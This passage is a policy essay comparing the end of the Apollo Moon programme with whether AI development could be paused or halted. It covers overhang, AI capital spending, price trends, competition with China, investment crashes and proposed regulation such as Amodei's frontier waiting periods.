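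Nuclear power had customers throughout. AI Impacts estimates that the countries that held back gave up $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year. It attributes the outcome to political decisions, accidents that served as warnings, and local opposition that grew into national movements. Nuclear power can therefore be used to answer the claim that AI is too useful not to build, and Apollo can't. But the halt to nuclear power was less complete, because existing reactors kept producing electricity, whereas no crew could go to the Moon after 1972.

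### The Moon and general stagnation

The investor Peter Thiel, quoted in The Nation (2025), says that the Moon landing in July 1969 and the Woodstock festival three weeks later mark the point "when progress stopped and the hippies won". He blames an ideology of peace and safety for the decades of weak growth that followed. According to a summary of his views in *EA as Antichrist*, he thinks regulating AI would be harmful, because he regards AI as the only likely source of technological growth in the near future and stagnation as a cause of conflict.

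This account of Apollo gets the order of events wrong, since NASA's budget was shrinking and the Saturn V production line was closing well before Woodstock.

The blogger Scott Alexander had answered the broader claim in Slate Star Codex's *Promising The Moon* (2014). He imagined telling someone in 1969 about mobile phones, search engines, brain scans and robot surgery, and then adding that some people believed technology had stalled. He argued that technology moves towards whatever is useful and profitable, unless a government or a tycoon pays for something else. He noted that hardly anyone moves to Antarctica, though it is a far better place to live than space. Once the United States had beaten the Russians, he reasoned, there would be fewer Moon flights until someone found another compelling reason to go.

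In November 2019 Alexander added a note saying that the post was wrong, because later research had persuaded him that technological progress in general really had slowed since 1970. The correction does not affect his explanation of the Moon flights, since a missing incentive explains why they ended whether or not other fields were slowing down. Apollo is therefore poor evidence for either side of the stagnation debate. This does not weaken the argument about AI, because someone who hopes to halt one technology would rather have a precedent in which the others carried on, as computers and robotic spacecraft did after 1972.

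### Overhang and the slow return

Some people who think a halt is possible fear what would follow it. If governments paused AI development for five years while computer chips kept improving, developers could train much larger systems as soon as the pause ended, and progress might jump. This stored-up potential is called overhang. A jump could be more dangerous than steady progress because researchers and the public would have less time to adjust to each new level of ability.

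In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Heninger summarizes his answer as "No." He searched several hundred graphs, from 21 case studies and a database with 135 entries, for a pause with an outside cause followed by rapid growth from better inputs. The closest match was the land speed record, which stalled in 1939 because of the war and rose little until 1963, when somebody first broke it in a car with a jet engine. The war had advanced jet engines for aircraft. The record then rose very fast for two years, but it didn't quite reach the old trend before stalling again. Fibre-optic cables show a clearer pattern of pause and catch-up, but the pause came from within the technology, because the next design needed three changes at once.

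Heninger gives some reasons for the lack of examples. Temporary bans tend to last or to be followed by strict rules, as the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA was. Investors and students lose interest in a field that a government has just closed. The paused technology's inputs also improve more slowly if it was a major source of demand for them, as AI is for advanced chips.

These reasons are plausible, but they also weaken the evidence. If governments hardly ever impose a complete ban and then completely lift it, history contains few real tests of overhang, so the lack of an example in several hundred graphs is weaker evidence than it seems. Some proposals for AI would be such a test. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) describes a plan from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, under which the United States and China would pause frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose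 systems, in 2035 and restart in 2040. The paper examines how long each country would have to respond if the other secretly pushed ahead, and how that time changes during the pause.

The return to the Moon adds another case to Heninger's. The pause had an outside cause, and computers, materials and manufacturing improved enormously during it. Orion still took 22 years to carry a crew around the Moon, and the landing is yet to come, which suggests that those improvements were not enough to produce a jump. Heninger's explanations fit well. The historian Walter McDougall, whose account The Roots of Progress summarises, describes how NASA lost talent and "institutional charisma" as its budget shrank. The most specialised input, the very large rocket engine, stopped improving because the Moon programme had been its only customer.

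This is only modest evidence against overhang in AI, because tight budgets and congressional politics might have slowed Artemis no matter what engineers had learned since Apollo. The program's commercial landers may also weaken it. SpaceX developed reusable rockets for customers who wanted to reach Earth orbit, while nobody was flying to the Moon, much as aircraft makers developed the jet engine while nobody was breaking land speed records. If such rockets make the next landings much cheaper than Apollo's, that part of the return to the Moon will look like overhang.

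## Whether the conditions that ended Apollo hold for AI

Maas thinks restraint is common but doesn't regard AI as a likely case of it. He names three features that seem to have helped in the past when a government or company gave up a technology on its own: a working product took a long time to develop, with an uncertain payoff and nothing profitable to sell along the way; a single institution controlled the work; or the public disliked the technology. Apollo had all three to some degree, but Maas thinks they are weaker or absent in AI.

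| Feature that helped past restraint | Apollo | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Long road, uncertain payoff, nothing to sell on the way | Strong: eight years to a landing and no paying customers | Weak: companies sell each generation of models |
| One institution in charge | Strong: NASA, on one yearly budget | Weak among developers, stronger among chip suppliers |
| Public aversion | Moderate: most people disliked the cost | Moderate, and now an election issue |

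The first score for Apollo needs a qualification, because the United States paid for all the work up to the first landing with nothing to sell. The lack of profit mattered afterwards, when the next goal on that scale was Mars and Congress would have had to pay for many more years before seeing a result.

Apollo was easy to end because NASA controlled it, and a single administrator could stop ordering rockets or cancel flights. Nobody has comparable power over AI, which several competing companies in the United States and others in China are developing.

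Maas's judgement is probably most out of date on public aversion. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 elections, in which voters signalled that they were "unhappy about AI". But the public has less direct power over AI than it had over Apollo. Congress could respond to complaints about Apollo's cost by cutting NASA's budget. Private companies pay for AI, so voters who want less of it need Congress to pass a law, and federal legislation on AI has largely stalled.

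### Who pays and what they get

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their planned spending for the full year at $720 billion to $740 billion. That is more than twice what the entire Apollo programme cost, after adjusting for inflation. Not all of this spending is for AI, but AI is the main reason for the increase.

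| | Apollo | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Main source of money | US government | Private companies and investors |
| Spending | About $309 billion from 1960 to 1973, in 2025 dollars | $720 billion to $740 billion planned by four companies for 2026 |
| Share of US GDP in a year | About 0.7 percent at the peak, for all of NASA | 1.4 percent in 2025; about 3 percent expected from 2027 to 2029 |

The AI percentages come from *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (Slok 2026) and cover capital spending by the largest cloud companies. The NASA percentage is the agency's 1965 budget of $5.25 billion divided by a national output of roughly $740 billion. The historian Thomas Haigh estimated in *Hey Google, What's a Moonshot?* (2019) that a project as large as Apollo relative to the American economy would have cost about $600 billion in 2019, or roughly 3 percent of one year's output. If the forecasts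 Slok cites are right, the cloud companies will spend the equivalent of a whole Apollo programme every year for three years.

What a programme's money buys matters more to its survival than the size of its budget. A larger budget does not make a programme safer from cancellation, and Apollo's size was one reason politicians wanted to cut it. Haigh describes Apollo as a very expensive way to do something difficult once, "followed by a few encore performances", with no direct economic return. He contrasts it with ARPANET, the government computer network that grew into the internet, whose first four sites went live a few months after Apollo 11. By the time the last Apollo spacecraft flew in 1975, ARPANET had received less than a thousandth of Apollo's funding, but it was useful from the start and kept changing to suit its users. Email became its most popular application, although nobody had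 used it to justify building the network.

Apollo's microchips did find other buyers. Each of its guidance computers used about 5,000 chips of a standard design, and according to Haigh this demand helped lower the price of a chip from about $1,000 to about $20. Chips kept improving after the Moon flights stopped because other customers wanted them.

AI is much closer to ARPANET in this respect. Haranas (2026), in *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off*, reports that businesses spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that Google's cloud sales rose 103 percent in a year. Cloud services include ordinary computing too, so the total overstates what customers pay for AI. It is also less than the $210 billion that the four companies invested in the same three months. Data centres last for years, so sales need not cover their construction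 in the same quarter, but the companies are plainly building for expected rather than existing demand.

### What gets cheaper and what doesn't

Flights to the Moon never became cheap, but the price of AI has fallen very fast by at least one measure. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. It found that the price falls about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. Roodman and Bye estimate that this is four times as fast as the fall in the price of DNA sequencing and 18 times as fast as the fall for lithium batteries. The price of a given level of ability falls by 66 percent a quarter at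 first, and by 32 percent a quarter two years later.

Customers have not seen savings close to 13-fold. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) compiled about 21,000 posted prices from 86 providers and found that, adjusted for quality, they fell by about half in a year. The price per completed task stopped falling, because newer models produce more text as they work through a problem and providers charge by the amount of text. Roodman and Bye's figure may also partly reflect subsidy. A reader pointed out in a comment on their article that investors have let AI companies run larger losses than companies selling the other technologies in the comparison could.

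Even on Zhu's figures, AI has an advantage that Apollo lacked, because buyers get better work for a similar price. But both studies measure the price of using AI, and the cost of advancing it has risen. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. Some of that pays for serving customers, but a frontier developer still has to commit far more money than three years ago before it knows what its next model will earn. Frontier development is the part of AI most like Apollo, and it would suffer first if money became scarce.

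### A race with no agreed finish

The United States won the Moon race with Apollo 11, and another landing added little to the victory. AI companies have no comparable goal after which they can stop. In 2025 Epoch AI found that the best freely downloadable models able to run on a consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the frontier. If a company stopped improving its models, its customers would soon be able to run equally good ones at home instead of paying for access.

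Winning the race to the Moon removed NASA's main reason for flying, but a company that won the AI race would have a more valuable technology than before and good reason to keep using it. The finish line in AI may be recursive self-improvement, the industry's term for AI systems building their own successors without human help. Many people in the industry expect AI to become able to do this, and the first company to get there might leave its rivals far behind. Governments could also see AI as a race to be won. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

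Competition also limits what a cautious company can do by itself. Anthropic's stated strategy is to lead the field and draw competitors towards safer practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company racing to build superintelligence to set an example also pushes the others to race. NASA, by contrast, could cancel flights in 1970 without worrying that somebody else would make them.

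### Why AI would be harder to lose

NASA lost the ability to build and fly Saturn V rockets when it stopped paying for the factories, tools and people behind them. A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run it without knowing how it was made. Many models are already free to download, so they would stay in use even if the companies that built them collapsed.

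The ability to build better models is easier to lose than the ability to run existing ones. It depends on continued funding for new chips, large data centres and researchers who know which approaches have failed. Without that funding, the researchers would scatter, much as von Braun's engineers did. If AI development halted, people would therefore probably keep using existing systems without improving them. This would be closer to American nuclear power, where old reactors kept running, than to Apollo.

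### Whether another country would carry on

The economist David Friedman, writing in the online journal Cato Unbound, makes a common objection to any attempt at a halt. He argues that a useful technology does not have to be introduced everywhere, "only somewhere", and that among so many countries at least one will probably accept it even if it is dangerous. He adds that people who would block a sudden leap tend to accept gradual change, and that a series of small improvements could lead from an ordinary computer to one with human intelligence.

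Friedman was talking about useful technologies, and no government thought a Moon landing useful enough to justify the price. Few could have managed one anyway. So the fact that no other country landed people there after the United States stopped does not refute his argument. The argument depends on another country having both the means and the will, and Heninger disagrees with him on this point.

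In *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, Heninger argues that most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities, and that these clusters are hard to build and do not simply move abroad when regulation destroys them. They need educated people, capital, the rule of law and the prospect of profit. Russia and China relaxed their rules to approve Covid vaccines before Western countries did, but their vaccines were less effective, which he attributes to the best medical research still being in the West. Copying is much easier than inventing, because the copier has a working design and knows it is worth having. Heninger concludes that governments can prevent innovation more easily than they can stop an existing technology from spreading.

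Heninger acknowledges that AI research is easier to do remotely than most research, and that anyone can send a finished system abroad as software. But frontier AI requires a lot of expensive hardware that governments can track. At several stages of the chip supply chain, only one or a few companies can do the most advanced work, so regulators would have to deal with only a few firms. Better algorithms might reduce the need for hardware, but Heninger expects algorithmic progress to slow sharply during a long pause, as talent and capital leave for other industries.

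China is the obvious test of these arguments. In *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, Parekh (2026) reports that Amodei estimates American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of it. That short lead favours Friedman's argument, but Epoch AI estimates that a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has just 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. The lag doesn't show whether Chinese developers could make the next advances themselves. If they could, an American halt would only change who was in front. If they stay close mainly by copying what American developers have shown to be possible, a halt would slow them too.

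Heninger also argued in 2023 that policymakers could not know whether AI's economic promises would come true, since every new technology comes with hype. That argument has weakened because, given the growth in cloud sales, a government that halted AI today would be giving up economic gains it could already see.

### If the money runs out

AI development could stop because investors stopped paying for it or because governments banned it. The first would be more like the end of Apollo, because it would not require anyone to judge that AI was dangerous.

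Investment has collapsed in other industries. Slok notes that American telecom companies' spending on networks reached 1.2 percent of GDP in 2000 and then collapsed, causing a mild recession. Cloud companies' spending passed that level in 2025. Investors have also made Google's parent company, Alphabet, abandon ambitious work. Haigh reports that in 2015 it spent only about 5 percent of its revenue outside its core business, and investors considered even that irresponsible. By early 2017 it had cut back its plans for delivery drones, modular phones and fibre internet.

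The AI companies are exposed to the same pressure. Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each in November 2026, and within weeks the price briefly fell below that, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). A withdrawal would do damage well beyond the industry. *Without AI spending, U.S. corporate investment in equipment would be negative* (Edwards, 2026) cites an analyst's finding that other corporate investment was already shrinking in February.

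A crash in AI investment could slow frontier AI for some years, but it is less likely to end it as completely as budget cuts ended the Moon flights. Apollo had one customer, and nobody else had a use for its leftover rockets. AI has many sources of money, some of its largest investors have other profitable businesses, and a bankrupt developer's chips would be useful to whoever bought them. The timing of a crash would also have nothing to do with safety. Investors might leave when AI was disappointing and fairly harmless, and return when it started to work again.

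### If governments decide to stop it

Withholding money was enough to end the Moon landings, so nobody had to forbid them. The United States did not need a treaty, inspectors or a way to detect secret launches, because nobody who wanted to continue had to be stopped.

People who want to slow AI face the opposite situation. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short public letter about the prospect of AI automating AI research. The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They warned that progress might outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that society might need "the option to buy time". But they wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to slow the whole frontier together. They asked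 the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. According to Fist and Khan, the number of signers later passed 1,300, and the official OpenAI and Anthropic accounts expressed support.

The letter did not call for a halt, and neither does Amodei. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", citing its benefits, the danger of authoritarian states getting there first, and his belief that companies can build it safely. He instead proposes a law for companies at or near the frontier. As Parekh summarises it, companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally. Government testers or licensed outsiders could block a release or even internal training, and evaluators would work inside the companies, as supervisors do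 in banks. A company would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. It could not proceed with a model that crossed set thresholds of ability without matching gains in safety and security.

Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days for the waiting period. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted 14 days and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The Straits Times sees the gap between 14 days and 60 as a sign of commercial pressure, which seems right. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A law would remove some of that pressure by making American competitors wait as well, but it would not bind Chinese ones. In his September essay, Amodei therefore also asked the United States to seek coordination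 with China on safety while keeping its restrictions on chip exports.

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that even these limited measures have been poorly received outside Anthropic. The new Congress may be more receptive, though Stanton expects that President Trump, who has dismissed calls for regulation, could still resist a bill. Apollo ran down when Congress declined to act on its future, whereas AI development continues unless Congress acts.
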